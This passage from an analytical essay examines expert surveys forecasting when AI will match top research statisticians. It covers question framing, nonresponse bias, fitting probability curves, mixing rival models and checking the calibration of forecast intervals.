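LEAP defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. Running it must cost no more than five times as much as the human labour. In a footnote to its post, the Forecasting Research Institute describes the bar more loosely as "top human performance", which would come much closer to milestone C. But the Institute says it gave panellists the detailed criteria,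 so those are the better guide to what the date means.

LEAP also didn't ask directly when AGI would exist. It asked for the probability that more than half the panel would agree, before 2100, that AGI exists, and for the year if so. The panel might take years to agree that a system qualifies, and the forecast would include that delay. A critic objected that the institute had presented an earlier LEAP result as an ordinary probability. The online forum discussion of *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's announcement, records the correction that the average expert had predicted that 23% of panellists would choose a rapid-progress scenario, which isn't the same as giving that scenario a 23% chance.

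The condition "before 2100" has a larger effect. The median expert gave an 80% chance that the panel would agree by then. Assuming it does, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Multiplying these chances by 0.8 gives unconditional chances of 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. Interpolating between the last two puts LEAP's unconditional median at about 2057, roughly seven years later than the conditional median. This is approximate, because it combines the experts' median answers to two questions instead of each expert's own pair of answers.

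The other surveys have conditions too. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* conditions its HLMI forecast on science continuing without disruption. A war or a strict ban on AI research could delay HLMI beyond the survey's date without proving the respondents wrong. A forecaster who thinks such a disruption is likely should move the date later before comparing it with an unconditional forecast for statistics.

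### Earlier dates for tasks than for jobs

HLMI and FAOL are nearly the same event, but the median forecast for FAOL was 77 years later than the one for HLMI in 2016 and 56 years later in 2024. That order is impossible, because once machines do every task better and more cheaply than people, every occupation is automatable. FAOL could come before HLMI, because HLMI includes tasks that nobody does for a living and FAOL requires only that people could build the machines.

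Most of the 2016 respondents answered the HLMI question and a subset answered the FAOL question, so the 77-year gap could arise without any respondent contradicting themselves. Grace and colleagues assigned the questions at random, so the two groups should have held similar views, and the gap is far too wide to be explained by chance differences between them. The wording must have changed what people thought about. Portfolio reports that the researchers behind the 2024 survey don't know why the gap is so large, though they suggest that the definitions and the way the questions were asked may contribute.

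One possible explanation is that "every task" makes people imagine a single very capable machine, whereas "all occupations" makes them look for the job that will be automated last, perhaps judge, priest or childminder, and give the date for that job. Another is that people asked about jobs add time for employers, unions and regulators to accept the machines, although the definition excludes adoption.

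Slow adoption alone would probably not explain the whole gap. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, the blogger Scott Alexander gives a 50% chance that it would take less than ten years to go from an AI that could do 90% of knowledge jobs to one that actually does half of all knowledge work. If survey respondents had added a ten-year delay for adoption, it would explain ten of the 56 years.

The form of the question also affects forecasts of the same event. Grace and colleagues asked some people for the year by which HLMI would have a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of having arrived, and others for its chance of arriving within 10, 25 or 50 years. Both forms estimate points on the same probability curve, but in a regression that adjusted for region, seniority and other differences, people asked for a year expected HLMI about 29% sooner. A wait of 45 years when people were asked for a probability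 would be 32 years when they were asked for a year. The effect is uncertain, with a 95% interval from about 1% to 49%. Since nobody knows which form gives better forecasts, Grace and colleagues averaged the two.

The economist Robin Hanson concludes that people shouldn't believe AI researchers who say 50 years. He argues in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* that the same researchers give different dates if asked when most people will lose their jobs. Hanson himself asked roughly ten AI researchers how far their field had come in the past 20 years. *AI Timeline Surveys* summarises the typical answer as at most 10% of the way to human level. At that pace, the remaining 90% would take at least 180 years.

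That method has a weakness, because progress has not kept a constant pace, but it relies on what experts have seen. A leading statistician could speak with more authority about how much of her own work AI does now, and did two years ago, than about the year HLMI will arrive.

### The answers closest to research statistics

Three questions in the 2016 survey resemble parts of a statistician's work. The one nearest to theoretical statistics was about a system that routinely proves theorems good enough for today's top mathematics journals. This is harder than milestone A, because the system also has to think of the theorems, but narrower than milestone C. The median was 43 years, or about 2059, almost the same as for HLMI. Only 31 people answered. First Proof's October results suggest that AI can now do the proving, or nearly can, more than thirty years ahead of the forecast. The results don't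 show whether AI can also think of the theorems, because people chose them.

The second question, which has more to do with data, described a system that spends time in a virtual world and then writes down the differential equations that govern it. Respondents expected this by about 2031. The task resembles the middle part of milestone B, finding a model that explains what the system has observed. But it omits much of what makes applied statistics hard, because the system can collect as many observations as it needs, with no missing records and no client to question.

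The third question was when machines could fully take over the job of an AI researcher. This is the nearest to milestone C, because it covers a whole research career in a neighbouring field. Grace and colleagues break the answers down by where respondents had been undergraduates:

| Job | Europe | North America | Asia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck driver | 13 years | 11 years | 10 years |
| Surgeon | 46 years | 41 years | 31 years |
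| AI researcher | 80 years | 124 years | 109 years |
| All occupations (FAOL) | 131 years | 169 years | 104 years |

Counting from 2016, the dates by which machines could take over AI research run from 2096 to 2140. The survey's date for HLMI was 2061, at least 35 years earlier, which is inconsistent because HLMI includes everything an AI researcher does. The Asian group expected machines to take over all occupations, including AI research, five years before they could take over AI research itself. A gap that small may be chance.

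The wording about jobs explains only part of this. Respondents also gave dates for truck drivers and surgeons, and these were much earlier than their dates for AI researchers. They evidently expected research to be among the last work to be automated. This ranking is more useful than the dates because the questions about all three jobs used the same wording.

However, it has its own weakness, because the respondents were judging their own profession. An AI researcher knows the awkward decisions in her own work but sees only the visible part of a surgeon's. Surgeons might have ranked the two jobs in the opposite order. A survey of statisticians about statistics would have the same problem, so it would be wise to ask AI researchers too and compare the answers.

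*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports on a newer LEAP question about mathematics. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. These famous problems each carry a million-dollar prize. The question is a poor substitute for milestone A because such a problem is far harder than an ordinary research theorem. It is also looser than milestone A, which rules out human partners, because substantial help from AI would count.

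One early set of interviews did include a statistician, Larry Wasserman of Carnegie Mellon University. Starting in 2011, the blogger Alexander Kruel asked researchers when AI would be roughly as good as people at science, mathematics, engineering and programming. AI Impacts' *Kruel AI Interviews* gives the median dates for the 20 who gave complete numerical answers as 2025 for a 10% chance, 2035 for 50% and 2070 for 90%.

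AI Impacts gives the medians for the group but no separate date for Wasserman. Gyrodiot (2020), in *XiXiDu's AI Risk Interview Series*, lists his interview among those that, unlike the rest, never appeared on the forum LessWrong. Even a precise date from him would be weak evidence about milestone C, because Kruel asked about four broad fields, allowed AI to be better at some than others, and required ability only "roughly as good as humans", which is well short of the best. Kruel also asked a more relevant question, whether AI would ever overwhelmingly outperform people at typical academic research or whether people would always play an important role, but without asking for a date.

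### Who answers, and what their expertise is worth

The AI Impacts surveys reach people who publish at conferences and in journals. Portfolio reports that employees of the leading AI companies are probably under-represented in the 2024 results, because those companies now publish less in the venues AI Impacts drew its list from. This could make the forecast dates later. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers from universities and AI companies. The academics were more sceptical that AI research could become explosively fast once AI did the research. People at the companies may know about results that outsiders haven't seen, but they also have more reason to believe in their employers' plans.

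Other biases could make the dates earlier. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that surveys may include too many optimistic researchers. People who think AI has little future are less likely to make a career of it. Optimism also seems to vary within the field. In AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, a collection of public predictions, people working specifically on AGI give earlier dates than other AI researchers.

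Most of the people AI Impacts invites don't reply, and this matters far more than the sample size. With 1,580 answers, the sampling error on a share near 50% is only about 2.5 percentage points either way. Nonresponse can cause a much larger error, which a bigger survey with the same response rate wouldn't fix. If one in ten people replied, and half of them expected HLMI by 2042 but only 40% of the others did, the true share among everyone invited would be 41%, far outside the sampling interval.

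Grace and colleagues checked for such a bias by looking up 399 people who hadn't replied in 2016. The non-respondents had been in the field for 11.1 years on average, compared with 8.6 for respondents, and had more citations. Neither seniority nor citations predicted a person's date for HLMI, which is mildly reassuring, but the check can't detect whether respondents and non-respondents with similar careers held different opinions. In 2017 Toby Walsh put almost the same question to a broader group and got similar medians, 2061 from AI experts and 2065 from roboticists, so choosing machine learning researchers probably had little effect at the time.

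The respondents understand how AI systems work and where they fail, but forecasting is a different skill. Grace and colleagues cite a long study in which experts predicted political events worse than crude statistical extrapolation did. They hope that AI is more predictable, because many technologies improve at a steady rate. A third of their respondents said they had thought only a little or very little about when HLMI would arrive. The median wait was 30 years among those who had been undergraduates in Asia and 74 among those who had been undergraduates in North America, a gap that is hard to attribute to better knowledge of AI. Past surveys have also tended to give dates that were too late, according to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*.

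LEAP's answers about METR's time horizon show what forecasters may be assuming when they give a date near 2050. When the survey opened, the longest task that AI completed with 80% success took a skilled person 1.5 hours. The median expert expected this to reach eight hours in 2030, and the median superforecaster in 2028. Reaching eight hours takes 2.4 doublings, which would happen by August 2027 even at METR's slow long-run rate of 196 days each. The experts' date implies that each doubling will take between one and a half and two years, about three times as long. Anyone who expects the measured trend to continue therefore has a good reason to expect AGI, as LEAP defines it, earlier than the panel does. Sharing the panel's caution requires an explanation of what will slow progress so soon.

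The respondents have no special authority on statistics. Some of the highly cited people who answered in 2016 worked in statistics, but Grace and colleagues didn't ask them about it. An AI researcher may know better than a statistician how fast models improve, but have little idea how a good analyst decides that a dataset can't answer the question. The best panel for milestone C would include both AI researchers and statisticians.

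### From every occupation to one field

If AI will do every job by 2050, it will do statistics by 2050 at the latest, provided that the general event includes the specific one. HLMI includes milestone C, just as C includes A and B, if "better than human workers" means better than the best of them. A consistent forecaster's median for milestone C then can't be later than her median for HLMI. In the survey of December 2024, this puts the median for milestone C at 2042 or earlier, again assuming that science continues undisrupted. The same argument works for FAOL, since research statistician is an occupation, but there it gives only 2098 or earlier. Consistent respondents would have put FAOL no later than 2042 as well, so a reader has to decide which wording drew the better answers. The HLMI question, which asks about tasks, sets a clear technical standard. The FAOL question asks about jobs,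 which makes people think about a whole career, including the choice of problems, the part of milestone C that AI has shown least sign of mastering.

LEAP's definition of AGI doesn't require milestone C. In a profession of 10,000 people, 1,000 are at or above the 90th percentile, while a top researcher may be one of the best 20. The definition also requires only 90% of tasks, so if choosing research problems makes up 5% of a statistician's tasks, a system could be very bad at it and still qualify. A panellist could therefore expect LEAP's AGI in 2050 and milestone C in 2070 without contradiction.

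She could also expect milestone C first, because LEAP's AGI has to wait for the slowest occupation. Let W be the number of years between the date when AI meets LEAP's standard in statistics and the date when it has met that standard in every non-physical job. Let D be the number of years AI needs to get from LEAP's standard in statistics to the level of a top researcher. Then

date of milestone C = date of LEAP's AGI + D − W

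If AI is ready to do statistics ten years before the slowest job (W = 10), and the last step to the top takes five years (D = 5), AGI in 2050 means milestone C in 2045. If statistics is one of the slowest jobs (W = 2) and the last step takes 15 years (D = 15), the same AGI date means milestone C in 2063. Using LEAP's date unchanged assumes that D and W are equal, and nobody has measured either.

Statistics needs no laboratory and much of it can be checked automatically, so AI should match experts in it sooner than in many other occupations. LEAP also requires that a company sell the system at a limited price and that most panellists agree it qualifies, which could delay AGI further and so increase W. But the 2016 respondents expected AI research to be automated much later than surgery, and if research statistics is like AI research, W could be close to zero.

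Alexander suggests that D may take a long time because it may be harder for AI to improve at the top of the human range than at the bottom, as there are fewer examples to learn from. Thousands of textbooks show how to run a regression, but only a handful of people have invented something as useful as the bootstrap. The Cybernews survey gives this a little support. In it, 22% of respondents said that AI had already matched a well-trained person, while only 6% said it had far surpassed the best human experts, though that is more than milestone C requires. But AI's rapid progress on research-level proofs suggests that the last step can be short.

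Alexander's own forecast is one of the few by individuals that include both a median and an interval. He gives AI a 25% chance of being able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2027, a 50% chance by 2034 and a 75% chance by 2045. As with LEAP's AGI, this could happen without milestone C, because research statistics might be among the remaining 10% of jobs. His median needs the same adjustment for D but a smaller subtraction for W, because his definition doesn't require AI to do the jobs it masters last. If AI met his standard in 2034, having met it for statistics two years earlier, and the last step took ten years, milestone C would arrive in 2042.

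## Setting the interval around a median date

Someone who gives a median date of 2042 may be nearly sure the milestone will arrive in the early 2040s or may have almost no idea when it will. An interval shows how uncertain she is. To set one, a forecaster states several dates with their probabilities and fits a curve to them. She then adds the chance that the milestone never arrives, combines the curves from rival models, and checks how often her intervals contain the true value. Each step can move the ends of the interval by decades, even when it hardly moves the median.

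### Asking for the numbers

Researchers can ask forecasters for the year by which an event reaches a given probability, or for the probability that it happens by a given year. In the October 2023 survey, as in 2016, people asked for a year expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) sooner than people asked for a probability. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that the 50% date was 17 years away for the first group and 34 years away for the second.

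Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, went back to the raw answers, before anyone had fitted curves to them. The median answers about HLMI were:

| Probability fixed | Years until then | Year fixed | Probability by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | 10 years ahead | 10% |
| 50% | 20 | 20 years ahead | 30% |
| 90% | 50 | 40 years ahead | 50% |

One group gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within 20 years, and the other gave it a 30% chance. The gap isn't always this large. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* says such framing effects can shift estimates by 10 to 15 years.

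The year question assumes that a respondent thinks HLMI is at least 90% likely to happen eventually. Someone who gives it only a 60% chance of ever happening has no year to enter for 90%, so she must leave the box empty or type an enormous number. Some respondents evidently typed enormous numbers, since the mean answer for the 50% date of FAOL was about 784,000 years, although the median was 70. The probability question lets a sceptic answer 5% or zero, but the years it lists may influence what range she considers reasonable.

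*Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy* cites a 2005 study by Teigen and Jørgensen, in which people were less overconfident when they could assign their own confidence level to an interval than when they had to produce an interval for a set level such as 90%. The benefit may be modest, because von Winterfeldt tested several remedies for overconfidence and found that fixing the values and asking for probabilities widened people's ranges only a little.

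Haran, in a dissertation on overconfidence, goes further and shows the forecaster the whole range of possible values, divided into boxes, and asks for a probability for each. For milestone C, a forecaster might put 10% on dates up to 2030, 15% on 2031 to 2035, 25% on 2036 to 2045, 25% on 2046 to 2070, 10% on 2071 to 2100, 7% on later dates and 8% on "never". The numbers have to add up to 100%, so she can't forget the late dates. She can then ask herself the other question, in what year her probability reaches 50%. The boxes imply 2045. If her first thought is 2038, her two answers conflict, and she should resolve the conflict before going on.

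### Fitting a curve

A forecast that gives only a few points on a probability curve leaves most of the curve undetermined, and the ends of a 90% interval usually lie beyond the outermost points. For example, the Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP forecast for AGI gave probabilities of 25% by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. All three were conditional on the panel agreeing before 2100.

A normal distribution, the symmetric bell curve, fits this forecast poorly because it implies that the event may have happened before the survey, which nobody on the panel meant. The quartiles of a normal distribution lie 1.349 standard deviations apart. LEAP's are 26 years apart, which gives a standard deviation of 19.3 years. If the curve is centred on 2050, the start of 2026 is 1.245 standard deviations below the centre, and about 11% of the probability falls before it.

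A log-normal curve avoids this. It assumes that the logarithm of the wait is normally distributed, so that the event is as likely to take more than twice the median wait as less than half of it. Counting from 2026, LEAP's quartiles are waits of 13, 24 and 39 years. The standard deviation on the log scale is ln(39/13)/1.349, or 0.814. For a 90% interval, the forecaster divides and multiplies the median wait by e^(1.645 × 0.814), which is about 3.8:

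24 ÷ 3.82 = 6.3 years, and 24 × 3.82 = 91.6 years

The interval runs from about 2032 to 2118. The lower end is sensible, but the upper end is inconsistent with the question's assumption that the event happens before 2100. About 8% of the curve's probability falls after that year. Cutting the curve off at 2100 and rescaling the rest fixes this, but it has the smaller problem of moving the median earlier, to 2048, and the upper quartile to 2062. A cruder alternative is to join the stated points with straight lines, from 0% in 2026 to 100% in 2100.

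| Curve for LEAP's conditional forecast | 5% point | 95% point |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 2018 | 2082 |
| Log-normal | 2032 | 2118 |
| Log-normal cut off at 2100 | 2032 | 2086 |
| Straight lines | 2029 | 2093 |

All four curves come from the same three numbers. Their medians lie within two years of each other, but their upper ends differ by as much as 36 years. A forecaster who wants a 90% interval should therefore state the 5% and 95% points directly instead of taking them from a curve.

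Adamczewski found the same weakness in the AI Impacts surveys, where each respondent gave three points. Earlier analyses had fitted a gamma distribution, a skewed curve with two adjustable parameters, to each person's answers. Two parameters can match any two of the points but not always the third. The fitting method also penalized an error of five percentage points equally everywhere on the curve, although moving from 94% to 99% is a much bigger change of opinion than moving from 50% to 55%. When the curve couldn't match all three points, it often matched two and missed the 10% or 90% answer. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, or odds of 9 to 1, and the fitted curve gave 99.98%, or several thousand to 1.

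The gamma distribution fit the answers of more than 15% of respondents extremely poorly. Adamczewski replaced it with flexible curves that pass exactly through every stated point, and also tried other standard families. Neither change made much difference to the combined forecast, because most people's gamma fits had been acceptable. The family of curves therefore matters little for the average of a large survey whose respondents gave their own 10% and 90% points, but it matters a great deal for a single forecaster who has given only a median and quartiles.

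### Adding the chance of "never"

A curve fitted only to dates eventually reaches 100%, so a forecaster who thinks the milestone may never arrive has to scale it down. For LEAP, the 80% chance of agreement before 2100 moves the median from 2050 to about 2057, as calculated earlier.

The quartiles move too. The lower quartile is where the conditional curve reaches 31.25% (25 ÷ 0.8), a quarter of the way from 2039 to 2050, or about 2042. The upper quartile is at 93.75%, three-quarters of the way from 2065 to 2100, or about 2091. The central 50% interval grows from 26 years (2039 to 2065) to 49 years (2042 to 2091), while the median moves by only seven years. The 90% interval starts in about 2029 and has no upper end before 2100, because a fifth of the probability lies outside the century. In that fifth, AGI might come after 2100, never come, or exist without most of the panel agreeing that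 it does.

These numbers are only approximate, because medians of separate answers don't strictly multiply. Three invented experts show how large the error can be:

| Expert | Chance before 2100 | Chance by 2050, if before 2100 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 60% | 50% | 30% |
| Second | 80% | 90% | 72% |
| Third | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| Median | 80% | 50% | 30% |

Multiplying the two medians gives 40%, but multiplying each expert's two answers and then taking the median gives 30%. The second method is the right one, but it requires the individual data.

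Some surveys have left out the "never" answers. In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019) asked people at three AI conferences when AI could do 50%, 90% or 99% of the tasks that humans are paid to do. They counted any answer above 5,000 years as "never". Of the 164 people who completed the survey, 15 (9%) answered "never" for the 99% level. Because no curve can be fitted to "never", they left these answers out, and their median wait of about 50 years describes only the people who thought AI would reach that level. Counting the 15 as zeros would reduce an average probability of 50% among everyone else in some year to about 45%. It would also keep the combined curve from ever rising above 91%, so a 90% interval would have no upper end.

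### Combining models

A forecaster for milestone C can consider at least two scenarios. In one, the measured trend in AI's time horizon continues and carries over to research. In the other, judgement improves slowly and computing power runs short. Suppose she models the wait from 2026 as log-normal in each scenario. Her trend model has a median wait of 4 years and a standard deviation of 0.6 on the log scale, which gives a 90% interval of about 2027 to 2037. Her slow model has a median wait of 24 years and a standard deviation of 0.8, which gives about 2032 to 2115. These numbers are illustrative, though the arguments for an early and a late milestone led to similar dates.

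If she can't decide between them, she can give each a weight of one half and average their probabilities for every year. The result is a *mixture*. With x for the number of years after 2026, and Φ for the cumulative normal curve, it is

F(x) = ½ Φ(ln(x/4) / 0.6) + ½ Φ(ln(x/24) / 0.8)

| Chance by | 2030 | 2035 | 2040 | 2050 | 2070 | 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trend model | 50% | 91% | 98% | over 99% | over 99% | over 99% |
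| Slow model | 1% | 11% | 25% | 50% | 78% | 92% |
| Mixture | 26% | 51% | 62% | 75% | 89% | 96% |

The mixture's median is about 2035 and its 90% interval runs from about 2028 to 2093. Changing the weights moves the median and the upper end but leaves the lower end at about 2028. With 70% of the weight on the trend model, the median is 2031 and the interval ends in 2078. With 30%, the median is 2041 and the interval ends in 2103.

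She could also average the two years for each probability, instead of the two probabilities for each year. The medians of 2030 and 2050 then give 2040, and the 90% interval runs from about 2030 to 2076. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of the field, calls averaging probabilities vertical and averaging years horizontal, after the direction in which one moves across a graph of the curves. The horizontal method generally gives a narrower interval, as it does here. It also gives only a 5% chance that the milestone arrives by 2030, compared with 26% under the vertical method.

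In *Context-dependent representation of within- and between-model uncertainty*, a paper on epidemic forecasts, Howerton, Runge and colleagues (2023) argue that the choice between averaging probabilities and averaging years should depend on what the disagreement means. If each model describes a different possible future, the disagreement is real uncertainty, and averaging probabilities keeps it. If the models are noisy attempts to describe the same distribution, their differences are closer to sampling error, and averaging the years cancels them out. The trend model and the slow model describe different futures, one in which AI's progress soon carries over to research judgement and one in which it doesn't. A compromise date of 2040 would be a poor guide to either. Averaging the years would make more sense for two forecasters who extended the same trend but measured its starting point slightly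 differently.

*Combining predictive distributions for time-to-event outcomes in meteorology* (2025) cites a proof by Gneiting and Ranjan that a mixture of two calibrated forecasts, which averages their probabilities, is too spread out. (Forecasts are *calibrated* if events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time.) *Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions* (2023) notes that averaging the years instead can give too narrow a result when the individual forecasts are already too narrow, and proposes averaging at an angle between the two directions.

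Individual forecasts of AI dates are more likely to be too narrow than too wide, since people usually understate their uncertainty. Howerton and colleagues point out that averaging the probabilities from such forecasts can improve calibration, because it widens the combined forecast, which offsets their overconfidence. Weather forecasters can estimate the best weights from past forecasts and outcomes. Nobody has such a record for milestone C, so the weights are a judgement, and the forecaster should publish them with the result.

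She should set the chance of "never" in each model before combining them. Suppose she thinks a lasting ban or a missing idea could stop progress for good, and puts a 20% chance of "never" into the slow model and none into the trend model. The mixture then has a 10% chance of "never". Its median hardly moves from 2035, but its 75% point moves from 2050 to 2057, and its 90% interval no longer has an upper end. If she instead took 10% off the finished mixture, the median would move to 2037, because the chance of "never" would apply to the trend model too.

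### Combining people

A survey raises the same choice, and also a choice between the mean and the median of the answers. Suppose five forecasters give milestone C chances of 1%, 2%, 5%, 60% and 90% by 2040. The mean is 32% and the median is 5%. The median keeps one person's extreme answer from skewing the result, but here it also hides that two of the five think the milestone more likely than not.

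AI Impacts has always used the mean of the probabilities. Adamczewski compared this with taking the median of the 2023 answers and found the same pattern for every milestone he plotted. The median curve starts below the mean curve, because a few confident optimists raise the mean in the early years, and later overtakes it, because a few firm sceptics hold the mean down. The median therefore gives a narrower interval. On FAOL alone, the mean curve reaches 20% in 2051 but doesn't reach 80% until 2843.

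He uses the median in his own summary, though he has very low confidence that it is an improvement. Its main advantage is convenience, since it gives the same curve whether one takes it across probabilities or across years. Averaging the years doesn't work when somebody has answered in the hundreds of thousands. Some statisticians prefer the geometric mean of the odds, which gives extreme answers more weight. If one person says 10% and another lowers her answer from 1% to 0.1%, the ordinary mean barely changes, from 5.5% to 5.05%, while the geometric mean of the odds, converted back to a probability, falls from about 3.2% to 1.0%. But a single answer of exactly zero makes that mean zero, and many respondents answered 0% or 100%.

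A third decision affected Adamczewski's headline far more. He treats HLMI and FAOL as two wordings of one question and gives them equal weight:

| Summary of the 2023 survey | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI only, mean of probabilities | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| HLMI and FAOL together, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The median date moves 26 years later, nearly all because FAOL is included. For either question alone, the two methods of analysis give similar median years. Anyone who quotes 2047 as the experts' date is using the wording that gave the earlier of two dates, perhaps without knowing about the other. Among 20 articles citing the 2023 survey, Adamczewski found seven that gave a date or probability for either event, and six of those reported only HLMI.

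For milestone C, the mean of the probabilities is the better default when opinions split into two groups, for the same reason that a mixture suits two rival models. The median is safer when a few answers look like typing errors or protest answers.

### Why a single year describes the forecast badly

The milestone is unlikely to come around 2035, the median year, under either model in the mixture. The trend model gives a 91% chance that it comes by then, and the slow model gives an 89% chance that it comes later. The mixture puts only about 3% of its probability on 2035, compared with about 10% on 2029, its most likely year. Instead of planning for 2035, a statistics department would do better to know that there is about a one-in-four chance that the milestone comes by 2030 and a one-in-four chance that it comes after 2050.

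Toby Ord argues on similar grounds that most people should have broad timelines rather than short or long ones. His first reason is that well-informed people still disagree after years of argument. A forecaster with a narrow range must think it very unlikely that the people who disagree with her see the matter more clearly than she does. Those people also come from different fields and rely on evidence that no single person is well placed to judge.

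Ord's second reason is that many of these experts have broad distributions themselves. He cites a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, who is known for early dates, of when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The most likely year is 2028, but the chance that it happens by then is only 27%. The median is 2030, and the 80% interval runs from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord thinks most people who heard "four years" would understand "between three and five" and miss the one-in-ten chance that it takes more than 25 years.

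Ord forecasts when transformative AI will arrive, which he describes loosely as AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median is 2038 and his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years. Even a log-normal curve isn't skewed enough to fit this interval. With a median of 12 years and a 10% point at 3 years, it would put the 90% point at 48 years, less than half of Ord's 100. A mixture with a slow component, or a substantial chance of "never", would fit better.

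Ord's argument needs qualifying because experts often date different events. The forecaster should convert their dates to the same milestone before treating the remaining differences as uncertainty. Ord also warns that a broad distribution doesn't entitle anyone to pick the date they like. He compares anyone who does so to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't.

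When there is room for only one sentence, Adamczewski recommends giving two points on the curve instead of the median. For the mixture, that sentence would be "Milestone C is unlikely (20%) by 2029 but probable (80%) by 2055."

### Checking the width, and common errors

Milestone C will happen once at most, so nobody can check calibration on that question alone. A forecaster can check herself on nearer ones, such as next year's score on a proof benchmark. If she gives 90% intervals for 20 such questions, about 18 should contain the answer. If only 12 or fewer do, she is almost certainly overconfident, since a calibrated forecaster would do that badly less than once in 2,000 tries if the questions were independent. Questions about AI rarely are independent, because one surprising year can make many of her intervals miss. The survey by Gruetzemacher and colleagues included only four calibration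 questions, too few to tell a good forecaster from a lucky one. Good results over one year are also weak evidence about a forecast for 2050.

Howerton and colleagues quote the usual standard, which is to make a forecast as narrow as possible without losing calibration. An interval from 2027 to "never" would almost certainly be right, but it would be too wide to be useful.

**Intervals that are too narrow.** In *You should forecast the future of AI* (November 2024), Carlini invited readers to answer about 30 questions about AI in the next few years. Half of the questions asked for a range that readers were 90% sure would contain the answer. If everyone were calibrated, about 90% of the ranges would contain the answer, on average over many questions. A few months later, *AI forecasting retrospective* (2025) showed that readers were overconfident, although none of the questions had been settled.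 One question asked what percentage of the other participants the best AI system would beat in a well-known programming contest. Readers could have answered 0 to 100, but their ranges were so narrow, and overlapped so little, that no possible answer lay inside more than half of them. Carlini found the same overconfidence on all the questions, among people who expected AGI soon and people who dismissed AI as a fad.

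His readers were not unusual. Haran cites research in which 90% intervals typically contained the right answer about half the time, and Soll, Palley and colleagues describe overconfidence as pervasive in *Overconfidence in Probability Distributions*. The evidence on intervals with lower confidence levels is mixed. In a 1969 study by Alpert and Raiffa, only a third of the true values fell inside people's 50% intervals. But *Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy* cites a 2007 study by Budescu and Du in which 90% intervals were too narrow, 70% intervals were about right and 50% intervals were too wide.

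*An idea for getting approximately calibrated 50% subjective probability ranges* (2025), a post on a statistics blog, suggests a correction based on Alpert and Raiffa's result. The forecaster writes down a quick, reasonable range without allowing for overconfidence, then makes it about one and a half times as wide. For a quantity that can't be negative, such as a wait, she does this on the log scale. If her quick range for a milestone were 13 to 39 years from 2026, its centre would be √(13 × 39), or 22.5 years, and each end would be a factor of 1.73 away. Raising 1.73 to the power 1.5 gives 2.28, so the corrected 50% interval is 10 to 51 years, or 2036 to 2077. The method only works on a first guess, because someone who has already widened her range to allow for overconfidence would be correcting twice. The psychologist Jon Baron, replying to the post, doubted that any mathematical fix would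 work consistently and thought that changing how people are asked might help more.

A symmetric range such as "2050, give or take 15 years" allows proportionally more for acceleration than for delay. Counting from 2026, its lower end shortens the wait from 24 years to 9, a factor of 2.7. Lengthening the wait by the same factor gives 64 years, or 2090. An upper end of 2065 is justified only if the forecaster has a specific reason to think that long delays are less likely than proportionally equal accelerations. Most of the arguments for delay, such as a missing idea or a lasting ban, have no natural time limit.

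A forecaster who treats the trend model as certain would report a 90% interval of 2027 to 2037. That range allows for errors in the model's inputs but not for the possibility that the model is wrong. Giving the slow model a 10% weight moves the upper end to about 2051, and a 20% weight moves it to 2067, while the lower end hardly changes. Relying only on the slow model is just as serious a mistake. It puts the chance of reaching the milestone by 2030 at 1%, and a 20% weight on the trend model raises that to 11%.

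Using several models helps only if they can be wrong independently. In the AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (August 2026), each author weights the three methods of estimating when the automated coder will arrive, and the model combines them. This is better than relying on the time horizon alone. But all three methods extend a recent trend in AI, so a slowdown that affected every trend would make all three estimates too early.

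## Comparing how widely expert views differ

Published dates for human-level AI run from 2027 to the end of this century. They differ partly because forecasters disagree about the future and partly because they answered different questions. Where the questions match closely, the median dates are only one to four years apart. A gap of roughly 15 to 23 years separates individuals who expect AI's recent pace to continue from the large expert panels, and different definitions can't explain it.

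### Disagreement within groups

Survey medians don't show how much respondents disagree. Adamczewski calculates that in the October 2023 survey of AI researchers, the middle half of respondents put the chance of full automation by 2048 at between 1% and 60%, and by 2103 at between 25% and 100%.

Part of this spread comes from the survey's wording, because Adamczewski's figures combine HLMI and FAOL forecasts and two ways of asking for probabilities. But answers to a single question also varied widely. For the chance of HLMI within 20 years, the middle 70% of answers ran from 4% to 75%. For the year by which HLMI had a 50% chance, they ran from 2030 to 2073, or 7 to 50 years ahead. For FAOL, they ran from 20 to 200 years ahead. Forecasts of the chance of FAOL by 2100 also cluster near zero and near 100%, so almost nobody's forecast is close to the average. HLMI forecasts don't split so sharply.

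Experts on the LEAP panel also disagree about narrower questions. Their median forecast on the Millennium Prize question was 60%, but the middle half of forecasts ranged from 30% to 81%, the highest tenth were at least 95%, and the lowest tenth were 10% or less.

Murphy and colleagues compare this disagreement with the uncertainty of each expert. If one pools all the experts' probability distributions with equal weight, then

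total variance = average variance of each expert's own forecast + variance of the experts' mean forecasts

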